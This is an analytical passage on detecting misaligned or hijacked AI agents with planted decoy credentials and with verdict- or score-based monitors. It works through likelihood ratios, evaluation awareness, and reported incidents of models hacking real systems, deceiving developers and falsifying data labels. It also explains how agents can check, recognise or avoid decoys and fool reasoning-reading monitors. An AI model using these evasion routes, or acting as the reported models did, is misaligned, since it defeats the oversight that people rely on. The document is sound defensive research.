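An alarm is still strong evidence that something is wrong, but the absence of one is now almost no evidence of safety. A company that relies on decoys alone, with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, loses more, because the probability that something is wrong after an alarm falls from 47% to 8%.

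Healthy agents may also recognise decoys. If nine in ten of the healthy agents that would have used the key by mistake avoid it, the alarm's ratio returns to 900. The ratio for silence stays at 0.91 because the decoy still misses nearly all the bad agents.

When misaligned agents avoid a decoy, they also account for a smaller share of its alarms. In the earlier example of a million sessions, misaligned agents caused 50 of the 1,000 alarms. If 45 of those 50 agents had avoided the key, and the hijacked, mistaken and overeager agents had behaved as before, misaligned agents would have caused 5 of 955 alarms. Their share would have dropped from 5% to 0.5%, and the number of misaligned sessions without an alarm would have risen from 50 to 95.

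Watching an agent for longer may not help. If every bad agent has an independent 9% chance of setting off the alarm in each session, ten sessions catch 61% of them. But if nine in ten bad agents always recognise the decoy, even ten thousand sessions catch at most 10%. Agents that run on the same model have much the same information about decoys, so the 10% figure is probably closer for them.

### When the agent thinks nothing is real

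An agent may also attack a target because it believes the target is fake. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models produced everything Astra saw, so it couldn't reach any real system. In some runs, it wrote malicious code for outside software projects and invented identities to deceive their developers. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

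Astra frequently considered in its reasoning that the environment might be a simulation, and sometimes spotted real flaws in it. OpenAI published the results with AISI's view that the attacks would be notably weaker evidence about the real world if Astra attacked only targets it correctly believed were simulated. AISI doesn't yet know whether this was the case.

Decoy evidence can weaken much faster when harmless models recognise decoys and play along than when dangerous models recognise and avoid them. Suppose a dangerous model attacks 80% of forbidden targets, real or fake, while a harmless model attacks 80% of those it believes are fake but only one in 1,000 of those it believes are real. If the harmless model believes every test target is real, an attack has a likelihood ratio of 800. The ratio falls to 89 if the harmless model recognises one test in 100, and to about 10 if it recognises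 one in ten. The second case is an eightyfold drop, whereas recognition by nine in ten bad agents cut the earlier ratio only tenfold. The drop is larger here because the false-positive rate starts so low that even a few harmless attacks multiply it.

A model that attacks whatever it believes is fake can still do harm, because it may mistake a real system for a fake one. If it does so in 1% of the cases where it could attack, it will attack a real system in about 0.8% of them. Claude Mythos 5 made this kind of mistake on the real internet. Doubt about what is real also appears in everyday work. OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness, or suspicion that the work is a test, in 0.76% of its recorded internal coding sessions. Most of those agents presumably did nothing drastic in response, but at that rate a company running a million sessions a day would see such signs in 7,600 of them.

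When an agent attacks a decoy it believes is fake, the attack is weak evidence that it would knowingly harm someone. It is better evidence that the agent's good behaviour depends on its guesses about what is real, in which case the danger depends on how accurate those guesses are.

### Hiding real secrets among fakes

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a formula for how often decoys catch an agent that cannot recognise them. They consider an agent that can see several credentials and also reads web pages or emails, which may contain injected instructions to leak one. The defender mixes *k* fake credentials with *m* real ones. If the agent leaks one of them, chosen at random, then

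chance of detection = *k*/(*m* + *k*) × (1 − miss rate)

The miss rate is the chance that the detector overlooks a fake credential in the agent's output. With 15 fakes, 5 real credentials and a 5% miss rate, the chance of detection is 15/20 × 0.95, or 71%. In the special case of honeywords, one real password among 19 fakes, with no misses, gives the 95% that Juels and Rivest calculated.

An agent that leaks more credentials is easier to catch. If it leaks two of the 20, it has only about a 5% chance of picking two real ones, and the chance of detection rises to 93% if the detector's misses are independent. Adding decoys also helps. With 95 fakes instead of 15, the chance of catching a single leak is 90%, but it can never exceed 95% because the detector misses 5% of leaked decoys.

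Adding decoys doesn't make an alarm stronger evidence that an agent is bad. A healthy agent that takes a random credential by mistake is as likely to hit a decoy as a bad agent that takes one. Suppose 90% of bad agents and 0.1% of healthy ones take a credential they should not. The alarm's likelihood ratio is then 900 with either 15 decoys or 95. The extra decoys do make the absence of an alarm stronger evidence that the agent is healthy, because its likelihood ratio falls from 0.36 to 0.19.

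The 71% figure assumes that the agent picks credentials at random. If it can identify a real credential nine times in ten and guesses the rest of the time, the figure drops to 7%, and adding more decoys could never raise it above 9.5%. Chauhan and Revankar call the formula a modelling assumption, "not a security theorem", and warn that it can fail if something in the agent's surroundings reveals which credential works. In their prototype, the agent doesn't need to know which credential works, because its tools fetch the real ones from a separate store.

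Many coding agents need to know which credentials to use, since they write the commands that log in. Honeywords, the fake passwords a website stores alongside a user's real one, work because the account's owner knows the real password and a thief does not. A misaligned coding agent, however, has the same files and instructions as an aligned one. Anything that helps the aligned agent avoid a decoy, such as a clear label, also helps the misaligned one, so a defender can often reduce false positives only by catching fewer misaligned agents.

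### Why believable bait invites checking

An agent can check whether a key is real instead of guessing. This creates a dilemma for the defender, which is the starting point of Gans's economic model in *Calibrated Bait* (September 2026). A decoy must be believable enough for an attacker to use it, but an attacker also gains the most from checking when a decoy is that believable.

A small example with invented payoffs shows why. Suppose an attacking agent gains 100 points by using a real key and loses 100 by using a fake one, because the defender then shuts it out. The agent can use the key unchecked, leave it alone, or give up some points for a check that is always right.

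| Chance that the key is fake | Expected gain from using it unchecked | Best gain without a check | Expected gain if checks are free | Most that a check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | −80 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Checking whether a key is a decoy is most valuable to an agent when the key has a 50% chance of being real, because the agent can then barely decide whether to use it. An agent that is almost certain either way can act without checking. A defender who wants as many decoys as possible without deterring the agent will end up close to that 50% chance.

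Suppose slightly under half the keys are fake. If a check costs 60, the agent skips it and uses every key it finds, so nearly half of its attempts raise an alarm. If a better tool cuts the cost to 5, the agent checks every key and uses only the real ones, so it never raises an alarm but steals as much as before. A security team that saw its alarms stop might think the attacks had stopped.

The same payoffs cast doubt on the 71% figure. When 15 of 20 credentials are fake, an agent that takes one at random loses 50 on average, so an agent that weighs the risk would either take none or check first. If checking lowers the payoff by 5, the defender would have to keep the share of fakes below 5% to make checking not worthwhile, and a random pick would then hit a decoy less than once in 20 tries.

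Defenders can respond by making decoys take more work to check. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) describes RedHerring, a system that plants fake vulnerabilities in a program's source code to waste the time of agents searching for real ones. Each decoy is different, so an agent has to check each one separately. An agent that skips everything that looks like a decoy also misses real vulnerabilities. This crude avoidance can therefore protect real resources, which the accurate checking in the example above does not.

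### How attack agents treat decoys

How often an agent recognises decoys depends heavily on what it knows beforehand. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a hacking agent that correctly identified honeypots in 19% of cases with its ordinary prompt and in 97% when the prompt included guidance on them. If the agent avoided every honeypot it identified, the share that could still catch it would fall from 81% to 3%. A company that measured its decoys' sensitivity using the agent without this guidance would badly overestimate how well they work against the agent with it.

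But an agent that recognises a decoy may still report planted data as genuine. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) covers attacks by ARTEX, a framework in which teams of AI agents break into systems. In ten runs, ARTEX described some item as a decoy or trap in its report. In five of those ten, it also presented a planted value as genuine in the same report. In one, it dismissed a planted password as a decoy and then reported a planted key from the same file as a real find.

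If half of the agents that recognise a decoy take some bait anyway, avoidance weakens the evidence less. In the example with 90% sensitivity, suppose again that nine in ten bad agents recognise the decoy, but only half of those stay away. The decoy would still catch about 50% of bad agents, and the alarm's likelihood ratio would be 495 instead of 90. However, the estimate of half comes from ten runs, which are too few to rely on, and the count covers only suspicions that ARTEX wrote down.

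Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, reports the highest rate. Its *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* ("canary" is another word for a decoy) describes 59 runs of an ARTEX variant, using six models, in a copy of a company's cloud account. The agents touched at least one decoy in every run. The median time to the first touch ranged from about a minute and a half to just under 13 minutes, depending on the model.

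Tracebit has a commercial interest in this result, but catching the agent in all 59 runs is hard to explain by luck. By the rule of three, the lower bound on the true rate is about 95% under the same conditions. Those conditions are a bigger concern than luck, because Tracebit planted nine traps in an environment it designed and counted a run if the agent touched any of them. An agent that recognised and avoided eight would still have counted as caught. The runs also included no harmless agents, so they can't support Tracebit's statement that no legitimate user has a reason to touch a canary.

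One of Tracebit's nine traps was a fake security report that labelled real, vulnerable resources as honeypots, so that an attacker trying to avoid decoys would avoid those resources too. Agents reached an objective in 11 of 59 runs with all nine traps, compared with 58 of 60 without them, but these totals don't show how much of the drop was due to the fake report.

Human attackers don't always fall for decoys either. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that human testers in a study by the security company Horizon3.ai took the bait about 37% of the time. Decoys were still useful against people, partly because an intruder who stays long enough encounters several.

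### How often models suspect a test

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) point out in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for any reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. A model that reasons about how a grader will score its code is metagaming even if it is unaware of any alignment test.

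In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models play research assistants at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. To see whether the models suspected a test, they counted how often a model raised the possibility without being asked, and also asked models directly whether a session was a test.

| Model | Mentioned a possible test, without reasoning | With reasoning |
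|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release version) | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

The team then asked models to tell simulated sessions from real ones recorded at AISI. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Simulated sessions that offered a chance of sabotage were easier to identify because their subject matter was suspicious, even though the simulated computer was convincing.

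Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task doesn't necessarily invalidate a test. If real safety research would make a model equally suspicious, the model should behave in real use as it did in the test. The same applies to decoys. An agent that distrusts any key left lying around will also distrust a real one left by a careless employee, and will leave both alone. Suspicion that comes from flaws in the simulation is a bigger problem for the test, because real systems don't have those flaws.

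One paper reports no sabotage by any of the four models tested, but warns that a model might sabotage research only when highly confident of escaping notice. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against careless sabotage than against sabotage by a model that waits for such an opportunity.

In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and told it to find out how and why they had deployed it. It identified AISI by name, inferred an employee's full name, reconstructed a timeline of research there and concluded that it was in an evaluation. The researchers hardened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information. They note that removing every detail may not solve the problem, because an empty environment can itself suggest a test. The experiment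 measures ability, since the agent was told to investigate, and an agent given a different task, such as fixing a test, might never look.

OpenAI tried to measure evaluation awareness in conditions closer to daily use. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's records, cut each conversation short, and had GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol continue from there with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these continuations, and Sol's in 2.8%. For severe misbehaviour, 34 of Astra's continuations were flagged, compared with 73 of Sol's.

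Astra had 53% fewer severe flags than Sol overall, and 57% fewer when OpenAI left out every task in which either model said it suspected a test. Stated awareness of the test therefore doesn't explain why Astra behaved better. Unstated awareness might, and OpenAI also found that Astra writes shorter reasoning than Sol, omits incriminating details more often and has more control over what its reasoning contains.

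A result from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, shows how much an agent's unstated suspicion of being tested matters. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Across all of Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being in an evaluation in 41.1% or 50.6% of samples, depending on how long it could reason. If it suspected a test in half of the 10,000 runs and cheated only in the other half, its rate of cheating when it suspected nothing would be 0.34%, which is still low. But if it silently suspected a test in 99% of runs, those 17 cases would have come from just 100 runs, a rate of 17%. Nobody knows how often Astra silently suspects a test, and Apollo concludes that the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

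Later models seem to be moving in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz infers that future Astra models will always be aware of evaluations unless OpenAI changes course, which goes well beyond the finding. Even if the inference proved right, the consequence would depend on whether such a model could tell tests from real work or simply suspected a test everywhere. If it always suspected a test, it would never behave differently because it thought it was unobserved.

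Anthropic's Siren results raise a similar doubt. Claude Mythos 5 misused what it found in 25.8% of scenarios, while the newest models did so in at most 1.6%. If the newest models had the same dispositions but held back when suspicious, they would have had to be suspicious in at least 94% of scenarios. Yet they reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios, which is odd for an agent that thinks it is being watched, though they might have recognised the bait only when they reached it. Better training explains the pattern at least as well as suspicion does.

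### From attack agents to misaligned assistants

Most measurements of how agents treat decoys come from agents told to break in, and they may reveal little about how the same model behaves in another role. As an attacker in Tracebit's experiment, GPT-6 Astra touched a decoy in all ten of its runs. In OpenAI's hacking exercise, where it had a legitimate target and the honeypot was out of bounds, it never attacked the honeypot. The two counts measure different acts, since touching one of Tracebit's canaries takes much less effort than breaking into a service, but how often a model goes after decoys evidently depends on its task.

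OpenAI cautions that Astra's zero attack rate covers only two planted services in unusually difficult exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypot in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, with its usual safeguards off. Recognising the honeypot is not a simple explanation for the difference, because Sol reasoned about it more openly than Astra did. OpenAI found that Astra's metagaming was mostly about whether the exercise was deliberately impossible, while Sol also reasoned about how the honeypot was built.

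Thinkst, which also sells decoys, explains that decoys work by exploiting an attacker's objectives. For example, an attacker who wants access to a company's cloud will want a cloud key. Whether the rates carry over to a misaligned or compromised assistant therefore depends on that assistant's objectives.

A hijacked assistant is the most like an attack agent, because its goal comes from an attacker. If the injected instruction is to collect keys, the assistant will probably collect fake ones too, since it has little reason of its own to be wary, though the attacker may know about decoys.

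An overeager assistant takes decoys that seem to help it finish its task and ignores the rest. Sol's 55.4% is probably better evidence about overeager assistants than about ones with hidden goals.

A misaligned assistant with a long-term goal has the most to lose from using a decoy. In the example with invented payoffs, an attack agent lost 100 if it used a fake key. A criminal who can start another copy within minutes might lose almost nothing, which would make checking keys pointless and could help explain why ARTEX touches so much. But if an alarm leads the developer to withdraw the model, the assistant could lose everything it hoped to achieve. If that loss is 10,000 and a real key is still worth 100, the assistant should leave an unchecked key alone whenever the chance that it is fake exceeds about 1%. Decoys might usefully deter such an assistant from taking keys, but they would rarely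 expose it.

The assistant may not be so calculating. Current models take obvious bait, contradict themselves within a single report and sometimes carry on after identifying a trap, so a misaligned one might well fall for a decoy. The rates for attack agents are still a poor estimate of how often it would. A more relevant experiment would train a model to have a hidden goal, give it ordinary work among real and fake keys, and compare how often it takes each. An untriggered decoy would be informative if the model took both equally often, but if it took only the real keys, the alarms would miss the kind of agent it is most important to catch.

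## Monitors that give verdicts and monitors that give scores

If some agents recognise decoys and avoid them, a company has to judge most sessions on weaker evidence. It can use verdicts, stopping an agent whenever it does something on a list, or scores, rating how suspicious the session looks and acting when the score is high enough.

### One session through both monitors

In auto mode, a feature of Claude Code, a second model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. From the description in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it would handle the session with the failing test roughly like this:

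1. The agent reads the test, searches for configuration and opens the file with the planted key. Auto mode allows the built-in tools for reading and searching files without a check, because they can't change anything.
2. The agent writes a command that logs in with the key. Auto mode sends this to a classifier, a model that sees the developer's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's reasoning or the contents of any file.
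3. The classifier gives a one-word answer on whether to block the command, with instructions to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the answer is yes, the classifier looks again, this time reasoning at length. It compares the command with more than 20 block rules, then with a list of exceptions, then with what the developer authorised. The developer asked only for a working test, so it would probably block the command.
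5. The agent receives the refusal and the reason for it, and an instruction to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode stops the agent and calls the user.

An even simpler rule would check each command only for the planted key and stop the session on a match, regardless of what the developer had asked for.

A scoring monitor might read the whole log, including the agent's reasoning. Suppose it starts from a base rate of 1 in 10,000, and that searching for credentials outside the project is 20 times as likely in a bad session as in a healthy one. After the search, the probability that something is wrong is 0.2%. If the agent then uploads the test's report to an address that appears nowhere in the project, and that is 30 times as likely in a bad session, the probability rises to 5.7%. The monitor outputs only this probability. The company separately decides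 how to respond at each level, for example by having software pause the session at 0.2% and a person read the log at 5%.

Auto mode's classifier also makes a fallible judgement and could have given it as a score. It is verdict-style because it outputs a yes or no about one action.

### How suspicious is suspicious enough

The right moment to stop a session depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that something is wrong, *C* the cost of stopping a healthy session, and *L* the loss if a bad session continues. Stopping costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average, because it is a mistake only if nothing is wrong. Continuing costs *pL* on average. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

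*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

If a needless stop costs $50 and a miss costs $100,000, the threshold is 50/100,050, or about 0.05%. At exactly that level, a company makes 2,000 needless stops for every justified one. Those needless stops cost $100,000 in total, the same amount the justified one saves.

A company can therefore be right to stop an agent that is almost certainly healthy, without reaching a verdict about the model. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a sign with a likelihood ratio of 5 is enough to reach the threshold for stopping it. An ordinary overstep in the SNARE tests had a likelihood ratio of about 5 at most.

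With the same costs, a base rate of 1 in 1,000 is already twice the threshold before the monitor provides any evidence, so under the formula, the company would stop every session. Losing $100,000 in one session out of 1,000 averages $100 per session. The company should reduce the agent's access before worrying about the monitor. A sandbox that limited the loss to $10,000 would raise the threshold to 0.5%.

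The formula also assumes that stopping prevents the entire loss. If a monitor detects a theft after nine-tenths of the data has been taken, stopping can protect only the last tenth, which again raises the threshold to 0.5%.

### The case for verdicts

Software can act on a high score as quickly as on a verdict; the delay comes from waiting for a person. Anthropic automated its response to verdicts after its cybersecurity incidents, when it built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A person who reads scores the next morning would be too late for an attack like the one by Mythos 5, whose malicious package reached 15 outside systems within an hour.

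A verdict also makes it clear who is accountable for what, because anyone can check the logged event against the company's published rule. This works best when the event is simple, such as the use of a particular key. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. Whether the user's words covered that is a matter of degree, even if the monitor has to give a yes-or-no answer.

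Another advantage of verdicts is that they have no threshold to raise. A team tired of alerts can quietly raise a score threshold from 1% to 2%, while deleting a rule is more conspicuous. However, the team can still dismiss alerts one by one. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives. Those flags were about flawed training tasks, not agents' actions, but as a result some of the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

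An agent's arguments also can't change the verdict of a rule about actions. This is why auto mode removes the agent's messages from what its classifier sees, since they might include an argument such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the results of its commands, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When it saw only the commands, it caught the most overeager actions but also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

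The classifier ignores everything else, so if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

### How two verdict monitors performed

A rule is useful only if the event it flags is rare in harmless sessions. In 2026, a developer of a tool for containing agents reported that fixed rules against single actions, such as running commands with administrator rights, stopped 50.0% of harmful sessions and 48.8% of comparable harmless ones. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.02, so being stopped was almost no evidence of harm. The rule on administrator rights went off in 33 harmful sessions and 33 harmless ones.

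When the developer downgraded these rules, the monitor stopped 9.1% of harmful sessions and 4.7% of harmless ones, so it was still only about 1.9 times as likely to stop a harmful session as a harmless one. In another test, the rules flagged any tool missing from an accurate list of what the agent was allowed to use. False alarms fell from 42% to zero, but the monitor missed all 54 harmful sessions because every harmful step used a permitted tool. These rates come from one developer's tests of one product and may differ for other products, but other monitors probably face the same problem, because many harmful actions are also normal parts of administering a computer.

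AISI has described a similar difficulty with monitoring its cybersecurity tests live, because both the behaviour it expects and the behaviour it wants to prevent can involve an attack.

Auto mode's rules require more judgement, and it did much better. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data thefts missed |
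|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears most of the false alarms from the first but also lets a larger share of dangerous actions through. For overeager actions, it raises the likelihood ratio of a block from 11 to about 208. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from about nine misses in only 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate between 9% and 30%.

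Even with a ratio of 208, most blocks are mistaken if dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, only about 2% of blocks stop a dangerous one. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 300 harmless actions has a 70% chance of at least one needless block, if the blocks are independent. If each needless block ended the session, auto mode would be impractical for long tasks.

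But after a needless block, the agent usually only has to try again. If another attempt costs $1 and a dangerous action costs $1,000, blocking is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 0.1%, and 2% is far above that. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and an alarm on the planted key could have any of the same four explanations. Anthropic blocks the dangerous action whatever the reason.

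An agent that needs to do something the classifier misjudges will probably ask for it again, so repeated refusals are not independent. If they were, a healthy agent would receive three in a row only once in about 16 million attempts, and three refusals would be very strong evidence of compromise. As it is, three in a row are a good reason to call the user, who can quickly settle the matter, but not enough to conclude that the agent is compromised.

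Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of important systems. It is meant for people who would otherwise let the agent run with no checks or approve its permission requests without reading them closely. Users were approving about 93% of these requests.

### The case for scores

Scores can combine signs that are weak evidence separately. In the session above, the search for credentials alone raised the probability to 0.2%, and the upload alone raised it to 0.3%. Multiplying their ratios gives 20 × 30 = 600, which moves the odds from 1:9,999 to 600:9,999, or a probability of 5.7%. With a rule based on either event alone, the designer would have to choose between stopping a great many healthy sessions and ignoring the event.

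The multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent in bad sessions and in healthy ones. A shared innocent cause can spoil it. Suppose that

- the search occurs in 60% of bad sessions and 3% of healthy ones;
- the upload occurs in 60% of bad sessions and 2% of healthy ones;
- in 1% of healthy sessions, the user has asked the agent to move a project to a new cloud account, which always involves both.

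If the signs are otherwise independent, both appear in 36% of bad sessions and about 1.02% of healthy ones, nearly all of which are moves to a new account. The combined ratio is then 35 instead of 600, and the probability that something is wrong is 0.35% instead of 5.7%.

That is still above the $50 threshold of 0.05%, so pausing the session would be reasonable either way. But a company that believed the 5.7% would put 16 times as much effort into such sessions as was warranted. A monitor that could read the user's request would recognise most of the moves and could leave them out of the calculation.

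Another advantage of scores is that a company can check them against what it later finds. A score is calibrated if, for example, something is wrong in about 5% of the sessions that score 5%. The rating of 60 out of 100 in the first example of a scoring monitor can't be read as a probability until someone has reviewed many sessions with that rating. Rare events require reviewing far more sessions. To show that something is wrong in no more than 0.05% of sessions at a given score, investigators would need to review about 6,000 of them and find nothing wrong.

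Finally, a score can convey doubt. Someone who sees 5.7% in the log knows that the session is probably fine but worth an hour of investigation. But people can review only a limited number of sessions. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's offline monitoring, which examines sessions after the fact, filters out false positives in a second stage and sends about 50 sessions a week to researchers. If people investigated every session at the 0.05% threshold, they would find one bad session in 2,001, and reviewing that many at 50 a week would take about 40 weeks. Only software can act at such a low threshold, so human review needs a higher one.

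OpenAI also uses several layers before people respond. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes of the model's internal activations, a model that reviews sessions, an agent that investigates them and a further automated investigation. Each layer receives fewer sessions than the one before, so it can spend more time on each. The drawback, as with auto mode's second stage, is that a later layer can't recover a bad session that an earlier one cleared. If each of four layers forwarded 95% of the bad sessions it received, about 81% of all bad sessions would reach people.

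Anthropic points out that any probabilistic defence will sometimes miss, and it has put most of its engineering effort into limiting what agents can reach. These limits don't require anyone to judge whether an agent is misaligned. Likewise, a planted key that gives access to nothing is safe whether or not the agent that uses it is misaligned.

### Replaying the incidents

Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the transcripts of the first three cybersecurity incidents. The offline monitor in the table is part of the system that sends sessions to researchers, and it includes the second-stage filter for false positives.

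| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live blocking monitors | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Auto mode | Would have blocked 66% of actions | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions, so probably missed the incident | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Caught |
| Offline monitor without the model's reasoning | Flagged about 50% | – | Would probably have missed it |

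Anthropic built the live monitors after the incidents to detect this kind of behaviour, so their perfect record is less impressive than it looks. A fairer test would use an incident that nobody had seen when Anthropic built the monitors.

Anthropic also tried the classifiers that stop users from using its models for hacking. They would have ended all three sessions within the first 7,000 tokens of the instructions, but the hacking in the exercise triggered them, and every such exercise involves hacking. Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests because they flag too much. Their sensitivity to a real attack is excellent, but in this setting their likelihood ratio must be close to 1.

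Auto mode would have stopped two of the three attacks. The third, by the research model, looked unusually like an intended hacking exercise, which auto mode's instructions told it to leave alone. When researchers simulated a refusal, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was refused again.

The result for the research model may be slightly too pessimistic. Its run lasted more than 1,200 actions, so if auto mode refused 7% of them, spread evenly, the twentieth refusal would have come after about 290 actions and the session would have gone to a person. But the refusals may have been bunched late in the run, and a model that is refused an action doesn't continue along the recorded path.

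The models' reasoning both helped and harmed the offline monitor. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated the activity as permitted when it could see that reasoning. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half the actions. The research model wrote in its reasoning that it had caused harm. The monitor would probably have missed the incident otherwise, since it didn't flag any of the commands or their results.

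Running the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would have caught both attacks, while either version alone would have missed one. Running both would also increase false alarms, but we can't tell by how much from these three transcripts because each contains an attack. If the version without reasoning also flags half the actions in harmless hacking exercises, its 50% on Mythos 5 doesn't help distinguish an attack from a harmless exercise.

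The monitor's mistake is another example of a shared cause. If the monitor reads the agent's argument, a bad argument can mislead them both, so they may misjudge the same situation more often than a company would hope. Pairing a monitor that reads the reasoning with one that reads only the actions helps much more than pairing two that read the same reasoning. Anthropic makes this point about auto mode, which can catch a model that hides its intentions but acts badly, while a monitor that reads reasoning can catch a model whose actions look harmless.

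A model that loses reward during training whenever a monitor flags it may learn to avoid the flags instead of the behaviour. Anthropic therefore modified the version of its classifier that runs during training to avoid giving the model this incentive.

### What happened when forensic science gave up certainty

Fingerprint examiners used to give verdicts that a print came from one person and no one else, and some claimed their method had an error rate of zero. In 2004 the FBI linked a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and called the match a 100% positive identification. Spanish police then identified the print as another man's. The FBI had found Mayfield by searching a database of millions of prints, and a search that large is likely to turn up a very similar print from the wrong person.

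In 2009 the US National Research Council reported that DNA analysis was the only forensic method that had been rigorously shown to reliably connect a trace to a specific individual. In 2016 a council of scientific advisers to President Obama asked for error rates from studies in which examiners compare samples from known sources, so that researchers can count the mistakes. In one such study of fingerprints, examiners who reached a conclusion declared a false match in one of every 604 comparisons of prints from different people. The advisers said the rate could be as high as one in 306. A study in Miami-Dade, Florida, found one in 24, though clerical errors may explain most of those false matches.

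A false-positive rate of one in 604 means a likelihood ratio of at most 604. If a suspect had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the source before the comparison, a match would raise that chance to no more than 38%. The match is excellent evidence, and can be overwhelming alongside other evidence, but it doesn't identify the source by itself. The invented figures for the planted cloud key gave a ratio of 500 and a probability of 33%, so the two kinds of alarm are similarly strong evidence.

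Many examiners and prosecutors objected that the studies did not resemble casework, in which a second examiner checks an identification, and that an average error rate is a poor guide to how often a competent examiner errs on a clear print. The US Justice Department declined to adopt the 2016 recommendations on what courts should admit. Its later rules forbid examiners to claim that their methods are infallible, but still let them report an "identification".

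Most American judges continued to admit such testimony, though a few restricted its wording. In 2019 a judge in Washington, D.C. limited a firearms examiner to saying that a gun could not be excluded as the source of a cartridge case. In 2023 Maryland's highest court ruled that an examiner should not have testified without qualification that bullets came from the defendant's gun.

Scores have also been challenged in court. In *R v T* (2010), the English Court of Appeal objected to an expert's use of likelihood ratios to assess a shoe mark, because the data on how common such shoes were was too uncertain for the calculation. Most figures for AI agents are open to the same objection. Calculating a ratio of 600 from two guesses doesn't make a monitor's report more scientific than a simple report of a violation.

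The division of labour that many forensic statisticians recommend carries over best to agents. The examiner reports how much more likely the evidence is under one explanation than under another, and the court combines this with everything else it knows. Similarly, the maker of a decoy could report how often healthy and compromised agents set it off, and the company could supply the base rate of compromise, which depends on what its agents read and what they can access. Calculating the probability that an agent that sets off the decoy is compromised requires both the maker's figures and the company's.

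### The lottery paradox

Even a very high, well-founded probability may not justify stating something as fact. The philosopher Henry Kyburg illustrated this in 1961 with a fair lottery. If it has 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. If that is enough to accept that a ticket will lose, we should accept it for all 1,000 tickets, which implies that no ticket will win. One common response is that we may bet that a ticket will lose but not assert it, since we know only the odds. The same applies to a company that receives 100 independent alarms, each of which means a 99% chance of compromise. The company is right to stop all 100 sessions, but if it announces in every case that the agent was compromised, there is a 63% chance that at least one announcement is false. Before stating that the agent in a particular session was compromised, the company should have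 evidence from that session, such as the injected instruction itself.

### Stop first, then find out why

A hybrid monitor uses a verdict for the immediate response and scores afterwards. A trigger pauses the session, and an investigation then estimates how likely each explanation is. Ghifiardi's mock service implemented the first step, cutting off a client for 15 minutes after the client used a planted key.

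The two halves need different thresholds because their consequences differ so much. Suppose that withdrawing a healthy model would cost $50 million and leaving a misaligned one in service would cost $100 million. The threshold for withdrawing it is 50/150, or 33%. In the earlier breakdown of 1,000 alarms on the planted key, the investigation would go like this:

| Evidence so far | Probability of misalignment | Pause the session? | Withdraw the model? |
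|---|---|---|---|
| The agent used the planted key | 5% | Yes | No |
| It also tried the key on the payroll system | 23% | Yes | No |
| A complete log rules out injected instructions | 76% | Yes | Yes |

The company pauses the session after the first piece of evidence, but it would be wrong to withdraw the model before the third. It would probably want to repeat the test before spending $50 million, since a few more runs cost almost nothing by comparison.

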